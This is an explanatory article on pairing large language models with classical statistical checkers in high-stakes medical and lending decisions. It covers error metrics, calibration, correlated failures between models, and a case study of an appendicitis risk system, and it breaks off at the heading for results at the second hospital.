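# Using classical machine learning to check large language model outputs in high-stakes decisions

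## What a statistical check on a language model is and how to measure it

A statistical check on a large language model is a second, much smaller machine-learning model that tests, limits or replaces what the language model produces. Researchers and companies in medicine, drug safety and lending use the two together for decisions in which a wrong answer can harm a patient or keep an applicant from getting a loan. The language model processes text, such as a doctor's note or a report of a side effect, and the statistical model makes one narrow numerical prediction.

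Engineers use the word validator for any separate component that accepts, flags, blocks or replaces a language model's output. Some validators are not statistical. For example, people can write a fixed rule by hand, such as a permitted range for body temperature.

### The two kinds of model

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Qwen splits input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training on a very large body of writing makes these probabilities good enough to produce fluent text. No step in this process checks the generated text against the facts of the case. In *A roadmap for medical large language models*, Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace both the strengths and the weaknesses of medical language models to this design, which does not inherently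 guarantee factual consistency.

The selection of tokens also involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often still produces different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, the company obtained 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0. With arithmetic that did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

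In medical use, how much answers vary depends heavily on the model. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers stayed fully consistent when researchers repeated the question. It also cites a head and neck cancer study in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers stayed consistent. Newer models' answers also vary. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) tested each model three times on 54 cases. GPT-5.1 had a middling average score but the least stable answers, and its score on one case varied by 11 points out of 15.

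A statistical model takes in a fixed list of numbers and categories, called features, such as age, white-cell count, or months since the last missed payment. It learns from labelled examples, which are past cases with a known outcome, and outputs a score. The same features give the same score every time, even when that score is wrong. The model cannot use information outside its list of features, even if a nurse has written it clearly in the notes.

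Logistic regression is one of four types of model that come up repeatedly. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and passes the total z through an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone can inspect the weights. But the model misses combinations of features, such as a blood value that matters only in small children, unless someone adds the combination as a separate feature.

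Boosted trees pick up combinations by themselves. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a number. Boosting adds many small trees together, fitting each new tree to the errors that the sum of the earlier trees still makes. XGBoost is a widely used program for this. It also learns which branch to follow when a value is missing, which is convenient if a language model has filled in the table from a note that omits half the tests. (A random forest combines trees as well, but it grows them separately on random samples of the data and pools their votes.)

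A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Its raw output is a distance from that boundary, and converting it to a probability usually means fitting a logistic regression to the distances.

Nearest-neighbour distance is simpler still. It measures how far a new case is from the most similar cases in the training data, and it needs no labels. For text, a program first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that documents with similar content are close together. A large distance suggests that the case is unfamiliar. Unfamiliar cases may be riskier, but many will be fine.

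People can read the weights of a logistic regression, but they can't read several hundred decision trees, so they usually explain a tree model's predictions with SHAP values. These divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, using a method from game theory. The program reveals the feature values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction, though in practice it uses shortcuts. Suppose the average applicant has a 20% predicted risk of default and one applicant has a 50% risk. The SHAP values might be +25 points for two missed payments, +10 for a high balance and −5 for a long account history, which add up to the 30-point difference. Researchers also average the sizes of SHAP values over many people to rank features overall, and *LLM4CKD* (2026) does this for kidney disease screening. SHAP values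 explain how the model reached its score, but they don't establish that missed payments cause default.

### Four ways to connect them

One option is to let the statistical model make the decision and use the language model only to extract the features from the notes. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes such a system for children with suspected appendicitis.

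Alternatively, the statistical model can give a second opinion by answering the same question as the language model, and a disagreement raises a flag. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) used disagreement with an XGBoost model to estimate when a language model's prediction of kidney injury was wrong. The usefulness of this check depends on the two models failing on different cases, because a mistake they share raises no flag.

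The statistical model can also filter inputs or outputs. It then estimates whether a document or answer looks problematic, rather than answering the original question. A modest example from language teaching is *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026), in which large language models rated the difficulty of English sentences and a separate embedding model with under a billion parameters identified the ratings that fitted badly with the rest. This predicted disagreement with human raters better than the large models' own probabilities did.

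Finally, the language model can receive the statistical model's estimate in its prompt, before it answers. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,000 credit card clients. Adding a random forest's estimated probability of default to the prompt made the language model nearly as good as the forest at ranking clients by risk.

Including an estimate in the prompt guides the language model but hardly checks it, since nothing tests the text that comes out. The output is also no longer an independent second opinion, so its agreement with the estimate is weak evidence. *Who Does What?* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with a doctor's judgement instead of an estimate. In six cases, the language model's output agreed with the doctor both when the prompt gave the doctor's judgement as positive and when it was changed to negative.

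Fixed rules can be used in most of the same places as a statistical check. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules, including a pattern in which the language model turns text into proposed facts and rules accept or reject each one. A rule can require that a quotation occur word for word in the source document. Such a rule tests its condition exactly and needs no training data, but rules also accept wrong values that satisfy their conditions. If a note gives a temperature of 36.9°C and the language model copies it as 38.9°C, a rule that accepts anything from 35 to 42°C will miss the error. A statistical model can score how unusual 38.9°C is for a patient whose other values are all normal, though it will sometimes flag a correct value because the patient really is unusual.

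Asking the language model to check itself is the alternative that takes the least effort, but the evidence for it is poor. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) cites a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" after a diagnosis, without giving them new information. Overall accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

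### Counting what a check catches

Any check that flags outputs sorts them into four groups: wrong and flagged, wrong and passed, correct and flagged, correct and passed. The measures of how well the check works are ratios calculated from the number of outputs in each group.

The catch rate, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags. The false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Both rates start from outputs already known to be wrong or correct. A pharmacist looking at a flagged prescription does not yet know whether it is wrong and needs the flag precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. Anyone who relies on the unflagged outputs needs the residual error, the share of those outputs that are wrong.

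Suppose a language model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are wrong, and a check has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The check catches 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and misses 20. It also flags 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only 80 of its 170 flags, or 47%, are correct. The other 830 recommendations pass, and 20 of them are wrong, a residual error of 2.4%. The check cuts the error rate among outputs used without review to about a quarter of the original 10%, and it requires people to review the 170 flagged cases.

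Suppose the same check is applied to a better language model, one that is wrong 1% of the time. In 1,000 recommendations, it catches 8 of the 10 errors and flags 99 of the 990 correct recommendations. Flag precision drops to 8/107, or about 7.5%.

| Share of 1,000 outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flag precision | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% | 18% |
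| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The check works as well as before, but false alarms come from correct outputs, and there are now 99 correct outputs for every error instead of nine. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.80/0.10 = 8. Starting odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 8 to 9, a 47% chance of error, while starting odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, a 7.5% chance. To get back to 47% with the better language model, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

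People routinely confuse the catch rate with flag precision. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a prostate cancer test that is positive in about 86% of men with the disease. This catch rate alone doesn't show that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, because flag precision also depends on how common the cancer is among the men who take the test.

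Studies of language models can mislead readers in the same way. A research team whose test set has as many wrong outputs as right ones will report a flag precision near the top row of the table, but a hospital whose language model errs once in a hundred answers will get the precision in the bottom row. As language models improve and make fewer errors, the flag precision of every existing check falls.

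It may do worse than that, because the calculation assumes a fixed catch rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes when a disease becomes rarer, but cautions that they can shift in some populations. This caution matters more for language models, because a stronger model probably stops making crude errors first, and the subtle ones that remain may be harder to catch.

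Rare errors also make the catch rate hard to measure. If a check flags 8 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from roughly 49% to 94%. If it flags 80 of 100, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. A study of 1,000 outputs with few errors can therefore give a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate but a very uncertain estimate of the catch rate.

In daily operation, staff review the flagged outputs, so they learn the flag precision within weeks. The catch rate and the residual error also depend on errors in the outputs that passed, so staff can estimate them only if they also review a random sample of those outputs.

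### Ranking and calibration

Most statistical checks give each output a score and flag it when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A single pair of rates therefore describes a check at only one threshold, and two checks are hard to compare if their makers chose different settings.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score's performance across all threshold settings. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for example a wrong output above a correct one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Datta and Prahallad tested a language model with and without a random forest's estimate. Without it, the language model caught 47% of the clients who went on to default, compared with 37% for the forest, but it also labelled more clients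 as defaulters, about 20% compared with 12%. The forest had the higher AUROC, at 0.79 compared with 0.72. With the forest's probability in the prompt, the language model's AUROC rose to 0.78.

AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, so a check with a respectable AUROC can still have the 7.5% precision shown in the table. It also depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their size, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

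Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often the outcome occurs. Among cases with a stated risk of 10%, about 10% should have the outcome. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called it the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning predictions omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

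The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, often ten, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. A model can rank cases very well and still be poorly calibrated. The appendicitis system had an AUROC of 0.982 at the hospital that supplied its training data, but its expected calibration error was 0.167, so its stated risks were off by about 17 percentage points on average. Conversely, a check that assigned every output a 10% chance of being wrong, when 10% were wrong, would have perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

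Calibration lets a team set the review threshold based on costs. If p is the probability that an output is wrong, and a review reliably finds the error, then review is worthwhile whenever p times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs fifty times as much as a review, the team should review every output with more than a 2% probability of being wrong. By that standard, even the check with 7.5% flag precision is worth using, at least until reviewers tire of false alarms and start approving flagged outputs without examining them. Decision curve analysis makes this comparison across a range of thresholds. According to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* (2026), studies of appendicitis models rarely report it.

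### Why builders keep the two models apart

The most common reason given is repeatability. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, argues that an audit trail becomes unreliable when two identical records can lead to different recommendations, and that a separate decision model removes the problem. Atkinson works for a company, Verificate, and proposes a pipeline of this kind, but the argument is common elsewhere. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (2026) notes that in drug-safety work, a system cannot be validated unless its results are consistent. A separate decision model guarantees repeatability only in the scoring step. If a language model fills in the features and produces different values from the same note on a second run, the score may also change.

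Separation also makes a decision easier to audit. An inspector can find which extracted feature was wrong, correct it and recompute the score. In the colonoscopy system described in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* (2026), the language model only extracts findings from the reports, and fixed rules make the decision. When follow-up guidelines change, the hospital can revise and audit the rules without changing the language model.

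A statistical model's scores are not automatically calibrated, although builders cite calibration as another advantage. Given the figures above, that claim needs some care. A team can compare the model's continuous scores with outcomes and correct them, but it then has to show that the correction works on new cases.

The last reason is that a narrow model is easy to test on known data. Its makers can run it on thousands of past cases with recorded outcomes, then on cases from another hospital or a later year, which is called external validation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators in April 2026, already describes how banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitor the model as conditions change. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks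 must choose suitable controls for it under their own risk management. A lender that uses a conventional model for the credit score can still test that model as the guidance describes, but the guidance does not cover a language model used alongside it.

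## Whether separately built systems fail on different cases

A second model is useful as a check only if it is right on the cases that the first model gets wrong. Its overall accuracy doesn't determine this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time may fail on entirely different cases or on exactly the same ones.

### The chance that both are wrong

Let A equal 1 when the language model is wrong on a case and 0 when it is right, and let B do the same for the checker. Over many cases, the averages of A and B are the two error rates, pA and pB. The product A × B equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the chance of a joint error. The covariance of A and B is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging gives:

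P(both wrong) = pA × pB + Cov(A, B)

If two models' errors are independent, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, and the covariance of their errors is zero. The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same cases and negative if they tend to fail on different ones.

On yes-or-no questions, a check that flags every disagreement between a language model and a checker misses only the errors they share, because both then give the same wrong answer. The share of the model's errors it catches is therefore 1 − pB − Cov(A, B)/pA, where A and B indicate errors by the model and the checker, and pA and pB are their error rates. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and the checker is wrong on 150, the check catches 85 of the model's 100 errors when the two systems' errors are uncorrelated, and fewer when they are positively correlated.

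| Covariance | Both wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Flag precision | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.015 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 40% | 0% |
| 0 | 15 | 85 | 135 | 39% | 1.9% |
| +0.035 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% | 5.9% |
| +0.085 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 10.5% |

Even a covariance of 0.035 lowers the catch rate by 35 points, because it is divided by the language model's error rate of 0.10. The number of flags also falls as the overlap grows, from 250 in the top row to 50 in the bottom row, so a team that sees few disagreements may wrongly conclude that both models are accurate.

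The covariance between two systems' failures tends to be positive because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this for computer programs by giving each case a difficulty d, the probability that a newly written program fails on it. Two programs written without any contact both fail on that case with probability d². Averaged over all cases, d² exceeds the square of the average difficulty by the variance of d. For example, if half the cases have a difficulty of 0% and half have 20%, each program fails on 10% of cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of cases, but the actual rate is 2%.

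Littlewood and Miller extended this model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs developed by different methods. Different cases may be hard for different methods, which lowers the chance of joint failure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the covariance can even be negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than independence would predict.

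### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The very high reliability expected of the method depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

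Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. They received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

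Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed or if it crashed. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs.

Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more versions would fail on the same input if failures were independent. They added the probability that no version fails to the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracted the total from 1. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this predicts about 127 inputs on which two or more versions fail. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed. This was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would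 have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Roughly half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of the two. A shared teacher does not explain this, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities.

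The method's main proponent, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written nearly five years after the first results. The critics called the work a "casual programming process" by classroom programmers, with too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

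Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a vote compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested independence. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested another 20 programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. By Knight and Leveson's account, that study also rejected independence.

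Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question. Nobody had shown that a stricter process makes failures independent, though their own experiment couldn't rule it out either, and it covered one small problem. They never claimed that voting was useless. In their reply, they report an average failure rate of 0.07% for single versions and 0.004% for votes among three, an improvement of about seventeen times. But an engineer who assumed independent failures and multiplied the single-version rates would have predicted a failure rate of about 0.0001% for the votes, which is roughly forty times too low.

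*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used 23 language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and three programming languages. The acceptance test was passed by 48 of the 69 attempts. The million inputs produced 429 coincident failures, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

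Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of all the failures came from a single bad program. Voting easily removes failures like these, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the programs share.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

The same pattern appears when language models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models and 12,032 questions from HuggingFace's and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and the researchers rated 450 of these by hand for comparison.

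For every pair of models on the Helm and HuggingFace leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

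Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace, and similar size also raised agreement. Even after allowing for these factors, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Switching to a more accurate checker may therefore not solve the problem of shared errors.

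The 60% figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. On a question with several options, a disagreement check can still catch a joint error if the two wrong answers differ. In the invented example with 50 joint errors, a 60% match would leave 30 undetected, compared with about 17 if the models chose at random among three wrong options. Some of the agreement may also come from the test rather than a weakness the models share. Accurate models miss mainly hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as sharing an error.

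A language model checking another will therefore probably catch fewer errors than its own accuracy suggests, and will likely approve wrong answers it would have given itself. Using a different model still helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among five programs. When all five came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. With a mix of models, it achieved 44%. Mixing prompts made almost no difference.

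The second model's quality also matters. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone, so using a stronger reviewer may explain the gain just as well as using a different one. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the original model. Song could not verify some of the same-model records, so the comparison is less reliable.

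### What makes two models fail differently

These experiments compare language models with each other. A boosted-tree model computes very differently, which should remove some shared mistakes. It cannot overlook a "not" in a sentence or invent a test result, because it never processes the sentence. It has its own weaknesses, such as a missing feature, but the language model doesn't necessarily share them. The overlap between a particular pair's errors still has to be measured, as in the kidney-injury study by Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava.

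Changing only the form of the output does less to prevent shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models turned programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. With two specially designed languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

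Training two systems on different data makes them less likely to learn the same mistakes. A language model may repeat outdated advice that is common on the web, while a statistical model fitted to a hospital's own outcomes isn't trained on that advice. But the hospital's records have their own distortions. If its doctors rarely tested older patients for a disease, the statistical model may learn that older patients rarely have it.

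Using different inputs protects against errors in the information itself. If a nurse types the wrong temperature into a note, every model that relies on the note will use it, whatever the model's design. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 cases in the invented example contain a mistake that misleads any model. The language model makes 70 other errors and the checker makes 120, independently of each other, so these overlap on about 9 cases. Both models are then wrong on about 39 cases rather than 15, and the catch rate drops from 85% to 61%. A checker that takes its values directly from the laboratory system would avoid mistakes in the note. But if the language model fills in the checker's features, the checker will use any values the language model misread.

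Shared labels can also make both systems fail on the same cases, and this is harder to notice. If a language model labelled the checker's training cases, the checker learns to reproduce the language model's mistakes. If evaluators also use those labels to score both systems, the shared mistakes count as correct answers, and the measured overlap in errors is misleadingly low.

Knight and Leveson advised against relying on chance for diversity. Hardware engineers look for causes that could disable several components at once, then change the design to remove those causes. For a language model and its checker, that means listing what both depend on, such as the same note, laboratory feed, labels or guideline, before comparing algorithms. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that assessing the remaining dependence is hard and has to be done for each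 system.

A team should run both models on the same labelled cases and count the cases that both get wrong. If the models have error rates of 1% and 2% and their errors are independent, the expected number of joint errors is two in 10,000 cases, so even a large study will estimate the overlap poorly. For software as reliable as aircraft need, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

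### A simple component that can override a complex one

The Simplex architecture relies less on diversity. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) so that factories and defence systems could install new control software without risking an accident. Running identical copies on several computers protects against broken hardware but not against a design error, because every copy contains the same error.

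Their alternative is to pair two controllers that may behave differently as long as both meet the same basic requirements. They compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which are less comfortable than a pressurised cabin but also keep passengers alive. The designers write the safety requirements, which rule out states that cause damage or injury, separately from performance requirements such as speed of response.

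*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, from the University of Illinois, describes the basic design, in which a complex controller gives better performance and a simple, highly reliable one is the fallback. A safety check monitors the system and switches to the fallback when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other. The two controllers can share many performance weaknesses without harm, as long as the fallback and the switch work whenever the complex controller goes wrong. Engineers can concentrate their testing and proofs on those two small parts.

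A statistical model running alongside a language model resembles this arrangement, but it lacks two things that make Simplex safe. First, Sha and colleagues assume that sensors can measure the state of the plant and that engineers know which states are dangerous, but no sensor can show that a diagnosis is wrong when it is made. Second, although a logistic regression is also simple, it is not verified in the engineer's sense, because its makers can't prove that it will be right on the next patient even if they can show that it was right on 90% of past ones.

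A closer match in medicine is a hard limit on a drug dose, which software can enforce whatever the language model recommends. Where no such limit exists, a system can at least stop when its parts disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A hospital can similarly send disputed cases to a doctor, if the doctor has time to examine them properly.

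## Appendicitis diagnosis: the language model reads and the statistical model decides

A system that stops whenever two models disagree needs a doctor to decide each of those cases. ClaMPAPP, Bateni and Abdolali's system for children with suspected appendicitis, instead does not use the language model to make a diagnosis.

Both kinds of mistake harm children. Bašković and Pogorelić (2026) point out in *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* that a child operated on without appendicitis goes through an avoidable procedure, as happened in about one in eight appendix operations in a recent ten-year series. If doctors miss a child's appendicitis, the child may develop a perforated appendix, an abscess or sepsis.

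### From note to risk score

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, first reads a free-text note and extracts values for 36 fixed fields, such as age, temperature, white-cell count, pain on coughing and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. Two of the fields are standard appendicitis scores, the Alvarado score and the Pediatric Appendicitis Score, which add up points for symptoms and blood results. The program calculates these scores itself, and only if it has every component.

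The system then checks the extracted values against fixed rules. Age must be between 0 and 18 years, temperature between 35 and 42°C, and the white-cell count between 3 and 50 billion per litre. If a value falls outside its range, the system marks it as missing or asks the clinician about it. XGBoost uses the remaining values to calculate a risk score. The language model then writes a summary that lists the score and the extracted values. It can suggest considering a surgical consultation, but it is not allowed to give a definite diagnosis or order treatment.

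The range rules are the only validator here. The language model never makes a diagnosis, so XGBoost has none to check. No component checks the final summary, so the language model could still misstate the score there.

Marking an impossible value as missing is safer than clipping it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a child has a normal white-cell count of 7.7 billion per litre, which some laboratories write as 7,700 per microlitre, and the language model enters 7,700. Clipping would change this to 50, a very high count that suggests serious infection, and XGBoost would treat it as a real measurement. Marking it as missing loses useful information, but XGBoost can handle the gap and still use the other fields to calculate the score.

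Units can cause errors even in the paper's example note, which gives "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", a thousand times too few. A language model that copies 7.7 enters the right value by luck, but one that correctly converts the count to thousands gets 0.0077, which the range rule deletes.

However, a missing value can itself affect the risk score. At the Regensburg hospital that supplied the training data, doctors could see the appendix on ultrasound in 87% of children with appendicitis but only 35% of those without (Marcinkevics, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2021, *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Diagnosis, Management and Severity*). A statistical model trained on these records may learn to treat a missing appendix diameter as a sign that the child doesn't have appendicitis. If the language model overlooks a diameter that is in the note, the child's risk score could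 fall for no medical reason.

### Errors that pass the range check

A white-cell count of 17 entered as 11 passes the range check, like the misread temperature in the earlier example. Any wrong answer in a yes-or-no field also passes, because both answers are permitted. The rules can't test an omitted value. Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge that their safeguards work better on implausible values than on plausible but wrong ones.

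Unfortunately, plausible errors and omissions seem to be the common kinds of mistake. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a large dataset of facts extracted from hospital discharge summaries. A manual check found mainly omissions (231) and incorrect attributes (157), such as a wrong dosage or category. A range check would miss all the omissions and probably most of the incorrect attributes.

Bateni and Abdolali don't report how many values their rules rejected or how many extraction errors got through, so the share of errors the range check catches is unknown. The only evidence of the check's value is how well the whole system diagnoses appendicitis.

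### Notes made from tables

The study used past records from two German hospitals. Of the 782 children in Regensburg, 580 supplied the training data for XGBoost and 202 formed the internal test set. Another 301 children, from Düsseldorf, formed the external test set and were used only for testing.

Both hospitals had released only tables, so Bateni and Abdolali had to create the notes. They inserted each child's values into a first-person template ("I am {Age} years old") and told Llama-3.1-8B to make the text sound natural without changing any facts. They then compared 31 of the Regensburg notes with the tables by hand and found 21 errors in about 620 values, or 3.4%. Ten were omissions and seven were contradictions. In three cases, the rewriting had made a finding vaguer, and in one it had turned a missing value into zero. Ten Düsseldorf notes had five errors in about 170 values.

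This method provides a known correct value for every field, which real notes rarely do. But the generated notes are much easier to process than a doctor's because they have no abbreviations, misspellings or outdated text copied from earlier visits. The same language model wrote and read the notes, and it may interpret its own phrasing more easily than a doctor's. The results therefore probably overstate how well the system would do in an emergency department.

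### Results at the training hospital

Bateni and Abdolali compared ClaMPAPP with six language models that answered yes or no directly from the notes. The table gives the results for four of them and for labelling every child positive.

| System | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Regensburg: false positives (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false positives (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
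| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| Every child positive | 0 | 116 | 0 | 71 |

In Regensburg, ClaMPAPP did best. It missed fewer cases and had fewer false positives than GPT-5.5 and o3-pro. Claude Opus 4.7 had two fewer false positives than ClaMPAPP but missed 34 more cases. The comparison with Llama is the most informative, because ClaMPAPP uses the same language model but only to extract the fields. Llama missed 21 cases when it made the diagnosis itself, while ClaMPAPP missed two, so the improvement came from the rest of the pipeline.

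Much of that improvement may come from local training data. XGBoost was trained on data from 580 children at the same hospital, while the language models were given only a prompt.

The way the hospital labelled its cases adds to this advantage. A tissue sample can confirm appendicitis only after surgery, and 265 of the 430 children in the 2021 study by Marcinkevics and colleagues had no operation. The researchers counted these children as having appendicitis if either standard score was at least 4 and the appendix was at least 6 mm wide. All 183 children labelled healthy were among those who had no operation. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Regensburg Pediatric Appendicitis* (2023) page gives the same rule for the full set of 782. XGBoost receives both scores and the diameter, so it can learn the rule from the training cases. The language models could have used the same facts but were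 not given the rule. The labelling can't explain the whole advantage, though, because the rule alone had an AUROC of only 0.79 in the 2021 study, compared with 0.96 for the best models.

ClaMPAPP's fields also include length of stay, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository defines as time spent in hospital. Nobody knows this when a child arrives with stomach pain, and children who have surgery may well stay longer. The 2021 models did very well using only measurements taken before treatment, so length of stay probably explains little of ClaMPAPP's result. It would still have to be removed before anyone used the system in an emergency department.

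Bašković and Pogorelić consider AUROC values near 0.99 in this field a warning sign, because they usually point to leaked information, easy cases or overfitting. ClaMPAPP's AUROC fell from 0.982 in Regensburg to 0.804 in Düsseldorf.

### Results at the second hospital

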